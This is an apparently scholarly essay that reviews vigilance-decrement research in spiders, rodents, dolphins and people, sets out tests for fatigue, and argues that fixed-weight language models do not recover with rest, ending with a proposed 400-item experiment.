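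The spiders might simply have habituated, so Melrose and colleagues tried two ways of reviving a habituated response. Neither had any apparent effect, and they concluded that the decline involved more than fading responses in the sense organs. Two failures are limited evidence for that conclusion, because the attempts may have been too weak. In an earlier thesis, *Habituation in the jumping spider Trite planiceps* (Melrose, 2015), the spiders' responses to a repeated stimulus dropped below 50% after fifteen repetitions, and a double puff of air revived them only a little. The thesis treats that decline as habituation, while asking for more tests, so much the same behaviour has been called both fatigue and habituation.

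Humphrey, Helton and Nelson (2019), in *Caffeine affects the vigilance decrement of Trite planiceps jumping spiders (Salticidae)*, gave each spider a drop of caffeinated or plain water before showing it dots on monitors. The caffeinated spiders kept responding for longer. They also walked about more throughout, so tired legs did not cause the decline. Humphrey and colleagues concluded that the decline probably arises in the central nervous system, where caffeine acts. As with Mackworth's benzedrine, though, caffeine may help a bored or sleepy animal as much as a fatigued one.

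Stimulants don't always reduce time-on-task decline. In *The effect of delta-9 tetrahydrocannabinol and methamphetamine on sustained attention*, Humphrey, Glass and colleagues found that spiders declined more steeply with methamphetamine than with water, because the drug made them more interested at the start.

Grottick and Higgins (2002), in *Assessing a vigilance decrement in aged rats*, extended a task in which rats respond to brief signals to 250 trials. Two-year-old rats performed worse as the session went on, while one-year-old rats did so only when the task was harder. On an easier version, the older rats did as well as the younger ones. Feeding the rats beforehand made no difference, so the decline was not just a loss of appetite for the food rewards. Nicotine, amphetamine and caffeine all reversed it.

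Li, van Kralingen and colleagues (2025), in *Time-on-task-related decrements in performance in the rodent continuous performance test*, checked whether mice were still facing the task. The mice earned strawberry milk by touching a screen when they saw a pattern of stripes, and had to hold back when they saw a snowflake. When the session was doubled to 90 minutes, the male mice got worse. Software that tracked each mouse's head on video showed that they faced the screen about as much as before, so they hadn't wandered off. But a mouse that was full of milk and no longer motivated might also keep facing the screen.

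In *Dolphin continuous auditory vigilance for five days*, Ridgway, Carder and Finneran (2006) played a half-second tone to two bottlenose dolphins every 30 seconds for 120 hours. Every 4 to 24 minutes the tone lasted a second and a half instead, and the dolphin had about 20 seconds to press a paddle. In five of these sessions the dolphins caught 87% to 99% of the long tones, and they did not sleep much more than usual the next day. Dolphins can sleep with half the brain at a time, which the researchers thought kept them alert.

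In two of the five watches, Ridgway and colleagues' own counts contradict their statement that the dolphins showed no indications of a vigilance decrement. In one, the male missed 22 long tones on the last day, after missing at most eight on any earlier day, and seemed to be asleep for four hours. In the other, the female's misses rose from none on the first day to ten on the last. The dolphins also got a buzzer and some fish for every tone they caught. Feedback kept the performance of Mackworth's watchers steady for two hours, so some of the dolphins' stamina may have come from the rewards.

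Branstetter, Finneran and colleagues (2012), in *Dolphins Can Maintain Vigilant Behavior through Echolocation for 15 Days*, had dolphins search for simulated targets with their sonar. In a watch planned for 30 days, one dolphin scored near the maximum until a winter storm ended the watch after 15 days. In the five-day watches, two dolphins missed more targets as the days passed, but fewer in each new watch. They also responded more slowly as the first watch went on, which Branstetter and colleagues took as a sign that they were "becoming fatigued or unmotivated". Slow responses cannot distinguish fatigue from lack of motivation.

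### Seven tests

The human experiments suggest seven tests for deciding whether a decline is fatigue. Items are equal if a fresh worker would find them all equally hard, and independent if a mistake on one does not affect performance on the next.

| Test | Human evidence | Rival cause it excludes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors rise on equal, independent items | Pupils do worse on the same question when it comes late in a test | Harder items late on, or one mistake causing others | Necessary |
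| The rise depends on work done, not on item difficulty | Six hours of hard exercises changed people's later choices, and six hours of easy ones did not | Difficulty, or the mere passing of time | Necessary |
| Rest restores performance by degrees, with the record of the work intact | Ten-minute breaks restored more speed than one-minute breaks | Lasting damage, or mistakes left in the record | Necessary |
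| Performance falls again on resuming | After a break, people returned to their earlier speed in five to seven minutes | A one-off fault that happened to clear | Necessary, but it need not be fast |
| The decline carries over to another task | Two hours of Sudoku lowered memory scores, but a few minutes of self-control barely affected the next task | Boredom with one task | Typical |
| An incentive partly reverses it | After two hours, the chance to finish early restored accuracy | A complete loss of ability | Typical |
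| Mere novelty does not restore performance at once | A new device reduced mind wandering without steadying people's timing | Habituation | Typical |

Mental fatigue is by definition a reversible state caused by work, so a machine counts as fatigued only if its state depends on how much work it has done and improves with rest. Rising errors are necessary only when the evidence for fatigue is a drop in performance, since extra effort can hide fatigue.

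Fatigued people sometimes lack the typical signs. Larger sums of money did not restore the memory scores of Gergelyfi's Sudoku players, and Mackworth's telephone call revived his watchers at once. A missing sign therefore doesn't rule out fatigue, but it makes the rival cause listed beside that sign in the table more likely.

Even a decline that meets all the necessary tests may not be fatigue, because a habituated response also recovers gradually during rest and fades again when the stimulus resumes. Knowing whether novelty revived the spiders would help distinguish the two, but the evidence on that point is weak, so their case remains open.

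### Language models against the tests

Some language models make more errors as a task goes on. The best evidence is Sinha and colleagues' turn-by-turn scores, though the large models they tested hardly declined when the earlier answers in the history were correct.

The evidence that work causes the decline is much weaker. Marwah and colleagues kept a question and its evidence the same and padded the text around them with neutral filler. With a context of 1,446 tokens, the model gave the prompt almost no attention from the first word it wrote, but with 192 tokens it gave much more. Lost attention has the largest weight in their Fatigue Index, so a long prompt can produce a high index before the model has done any work, and that is not fatigue.

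Reading filler could also count as work, because the model has to process every token. In that case, hard problems should lower later accuracy more than filler of the same length does. If both lower it equally, the length of the text is enough to explain the decline.

A more basic difficulty is that a model can be in the same state whether it did the work or only received the result. Suppose a model writes answers to 200 problems, and a second copy of the model receives those answers as ready-made text. If the two contexts are identical, both copies calculate the same probabilities for the next token. A person, however, would be affected differently by doing 200 sums than by reading 200 finished ones.

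The published studies provide little evidence on carry-over, incentives or novelty. Incentives would be hard to test because the only way to offer a model a reward mid-run is to add words to its context. A promise such as "accurate answers now matter a great deal" also reminds the model of the task. A fair test would compare it with a reminder of the same length that promises nothing, with both given early and late in the run. Novelty raises the same problem, since a new stimulus is also more text to a language model.

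### Why a pause changes nothing

Rest should be the easiest of the tests to run on a machine, but for present language models the result follows from how they work. The calculation has two inputs, the fixed weights and the context:

probabilities for the next token = f(weights, context)

If the software stops after item 200 and waits for an hour, both inputs stay the same, so the probabilities do too. The model may still pick a different word, because the choice involves chance, and the hardware may round some numbers differently, but neither depends on how long the software waited.

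The software usually stores intermediate results for the earlier text so that it doesn't have to recalculate them for every new token. These results depend only on the weights and the context. If an engineer deletes them and recalculates them from the same text, the same numbers come back, apart from rounding. A tired state therefore can't build up in them separately from the text.

People, by contrast, recover just by waiting. Someone who sits quietly for ten minutes after a long task still remembers the instructions and what he has done, yet responds faster than he did at the end of the task.

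An AI service can behave differently after a pause for reasons other than rest. It may add the time of day to the context, shorten an old conversation to save space, or switch to a newer model overnight. An agent that waits may find that a web page has changed. In each case the input or the model is different, and the pause itself had no effect. A machine could in principle recover by resting if its weights shifted while it worked and drifted back while it was idle.

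Deleting a model's context is more like replacing a tired clerk than letting him rest. It will often restore accuracy if a long text was the problem. But Kraepelin's method for measuring fatigue relied on a rest that removes the fatigue and leaves the practice, whereas deleting the context removes everything, including any helpful worked examples and partial results. In Sinha and colleagues' task, where the model kept a running total, the total would be lost.

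Correcting the earlier answers helped Sinha and colleagues' models, and no amount of rest would have done that.

*Automatically Managing AI Fatigue Through Performance Tracking and Memory Summaries* (Raithatha and Kayande, 2026) describes a system that blurs the distinction between resting and receiving a different input. Software monitors an agent's word choice for early signs of decay, then pauses the agent for a "sleep cycle" while a second AI condenses the agent's memory into a summary. The paper calls the pause a brief rest, but the agent resumes with different text, and any improvement would come from the summary. Pausing the agent for the same time without summarising anything would test this.

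The best argument for treating the clearing of old text from a language model's context as rest is that human recovery may also involve clearing something out. If glutamate builds up during a day of hard mental work, as Holgado and colleagues mention, rest may help by removing it. One difference is that removing glutamate leaves a person's memory of the work intact, whereas deleting the old text also deletes the model's memory of the work.

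Engineers can partly get round this by moving the old text to a file that the agent can search. This shortens the context without losing the record, and it is the closest that present systems come to rest. Unlike the benefit of rest, however, the benefit would depend on which text they moved and not on how long the agent was idle.

### Three standards for using the word

Whether a language model can be fatigued depends partly on how much the word requires. Researchers disagree about this for people as well.

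Someone could reasonably hold that a decline in performance is enough. *Examining the Role of Task Requirements* (Gartenberg, Gunzelmann and colleagues, 2018) calls the vigilance decrement "a prevalent example of cognitive fatigue", and many experimenters have called people fatigued without testing in each case whether rest removed the decline. It would be unfair to ask more of machines. This standard also avoids Muscio's problem, because nobody has to identify a hidden state before measuring it. And anyone who relies on a worker or an agent mainly needs to know when the output starts to get worse, whatever the reason.

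Several language models count as fatigued by this standard. They include the models in Hou and colleagues' study when the strings are long, and the models that lost accuracy from turn to turn in Sinha and colleagues' task. Models that followed 64 logical steps without a mistake do not count as fatigued over that many steps.

If a decline in performance is enough to count as fatigue, the word covers far too much. Bored people, sleepy people and people who have learned that signals are rare all show a vigilance decrement. Researchers have spent a century trying to separate these causes, and a standard that ignores them discards most of what the experiments found. Skau and colleagues' word "fatigability" would be better for anyone who wants to make no claim about the cause, since it refers only to the fall in performance.

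The definition of fatigue should require recovery with rest, because a state that rest cannot relieve is closer to damage or to learning. This requirement doesn't depend on any theory of what fatigue is, and an experimenter can apply it to a person, a rat or a machine without asking how any of them feels. It also makes the word useful, because people who hear that a worker is fatigued expect a break to help.

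Language models with fixed weights do not meet this standard. Their performance does not recover after a pause, and the measures that do restore it work by changing the text the model is processing. Better results on longer tasks would not change this conclusion, though a different kind of machine might meet the standard.

Others will say that fatigue, in the ordinary meaning of the word, has to involve a feeling or at least a change in motivation. Thorndike's emphasis on the wish to work fits this view, and *Brain Connectivity Analysis Under Semantic Vigilance and Enhanced Mental States* lists motivational control among the main theories of the vigilance decrement, alongside overload and underload. On this view, someone who keeps up perfect scores through sheer effort is fatigued, and a device's slowing down is not enough to show that it is.

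Nobody has shown that a language model meets this standard, and it is hard to see how behaviour could show it. Researchers can ask people how tired they feel, but a model that writes "I'm getting tired" late in a long conversation may be imitating people who wrote the same thing in its training text. An experimenter could instead look for a change in the model's choices, as Blain's team did with people, by offering it hard and easy problems early and late in a run. But a shift towards easy problems might only mean that the model was continuing a pattern in its context.

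Marwah and colleagues use their term only as an analogy and do not claim that their models have such a state. The case of the spiders is also undecided by this standard. Humphrey, Glass and colleagues suggest only that the drugs may have changed the spiders' motivation.

### Metal, muscle and hot laptops

It is reasonable to require that a language model recover with rest before calling it cognitively fatigued, because the term "cognitive fatigue" is borrowed from psychology and leads people to expect that rest will help. A metal beam can be fatigued without recovering, but "metal fatigue" is a separate technical term for damage that builds up under repeated loads, and people don't expect a beam to benefit from rest.

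Language models do not fit the engineering sense of fatigue either, in which each load weakens a beam and leaves it less able to bear the next. A long conversation does not change a model's weights, so the next conversation starts with the same model.

Muscle fatigue is closer to mental fatigue and poses no problem for the tests. A muscle that contracts repeatedly produces less force, regains it with rest, and loses it again with more work. The muscle need not feel anything, which is a fair argument against requiring a machine to feel fatigue, but not against requiring it to recover.

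The tests miss some people who are fatigued. The girls in Kano's spinning mill hardly slowed over a shift, perhaps because exhaustion had already slowed them before it began. The tests can show whether fatigue explains a particular decline, but steady performance does not show that someone is well rested.

The more awkward objection is that the tests are too lenient. A laptop that runs a heavy program for an hour gets hot, and its processor slows down to prevent damage. The longer it works, the more slowly it does equal jobs, and a harder load heats it faster. It speeds up gradually when idle, without losing any files, and slows again when the load returns. The slowing also carries over to other programs. Except that it loses speed rather than accuracy, the laptop passes every necessary test and one of the typical ones.

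A laptop that slows down as it overheats would fail the incentive test, since no reward will make a hot processor run faster. But responding to incentives is only a typical sign of fatigue, so this failure does not settle whether the laptop counts as fatigued. The tests identify a pattern of behaviour, which other knowledge can then explain. Anyone can measure the laptop's temperature, and "overheated" is a more informative description than "fatigued". Nobody yet has a comparable measurement for a person or a spider, so "fatigue" remains a useful name for whatever produces the pattern in them. Passing the tests would justify describing a machine's behaviour as fatigue-like, but would not show whether the machine felt anything.

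Heat can slow language models too, because they run on processors, and a pause would then restore their speed. They would still choose the same words, since a slower processor carries out the same calculation.

### An experiment with 400 items

The studies of language models mostly compare tasks of different lengths or let the history build up without interruption. A better experiment would interrupt the same long task in several ways. Each item could be a short string in which the model replaces every letter with the next one in the alphabet, as in one of Hou and colleagues' tasks. The strings would be long enough that a fresh model gets about 90% of them right, because a model that made no mistakes at first would not show a decline until very late. The experimenters would present 400 strings one at a time, in a new random order for each run, and mark each answer separately.

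The main runs would all be the same up to item 200. Some would then continue without a break, while others would wait a minute, ten minutes or an hour with the context untouched. In another group, the experimenters would delete everything from the context except the instructions. The last group would do sums of similar difficulty for items 201 to 250 and then return to the letters. Separate runs would start with the sums, to show how well a fresh model does on them.

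| Explanation | Continuous work | Pause | Cleared context | Changed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant error rate | Stays at 90% | Stays at 90% | Stays at 90% | Normal on sums and letters |
| Long context | Falls | No gain | Back to 90%, then falls again | Worse than fresh on sums, no gain on letters |
| Copying earlier mistakes | Falls most in runs with many early mistakes | No gain | Back to 90%, then falls again | Sums may suffer less, little gain on letters |
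| Habituation to one task | Falls | Gains more from a longer pause | No gain | Normal on sums, letters recover |
| Fatigue | Falls | Gains more from a longer pause, then falls again | No gain without time to rest | Some loss on sums, letters recover partly |

Clearing the context is the best way to tell the explanations apart. If fatigue were something other than the text, instantly deleting the text would not remove the fatigue, just as taking away a clerk's finished pages does not refresh him. If the length of the text or the mistakes in it cause the decline, deleting the text should restore performance and a pause should not.

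A long context and copied mistakes would both make accuracy fall during a run. To separate them, experimenters could replace the model's wrong answers with correct ones as the run proceeds, as Sinha and colleagues did. If accuracy then held steady, the mistakes were the cause. Replacing the first 200 items with neutral text of the same length would show whether accuracy drops even when the model has not worked through any problems first.

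Fifty runs of each kind would give 5,000 answers for every block of 100 items. A fall in accuracy from 90% to 88% would then be about three times its standard error, which is enough to detect it. This assumes the answers within a run are independent. If some runs go much worse than others, the experimenters would need more runs.

Researchers can predict from a model's design that a pause alone will not restore its accuracy, but they should still test this. If accuracy rose after an hour's wait on a commercial service, they should first check whether the service had shortened the conversation in the meantime. They could rule this out by running the model on their own computers and saving the context before and after the wait.

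People should do the experiment too. At ten seconds an item, 400 items take a little over an hour, long enough to produce a decline in most laboratory tasks. The equivalent of clearing the model's context would be taking away people's finished answers without giving them a rest. If the pause didn't help people either, the task would be too short or too easy to reveal fatigue, and the experimenters would have to lengthen it before concluding anything from the model's failure to recover.
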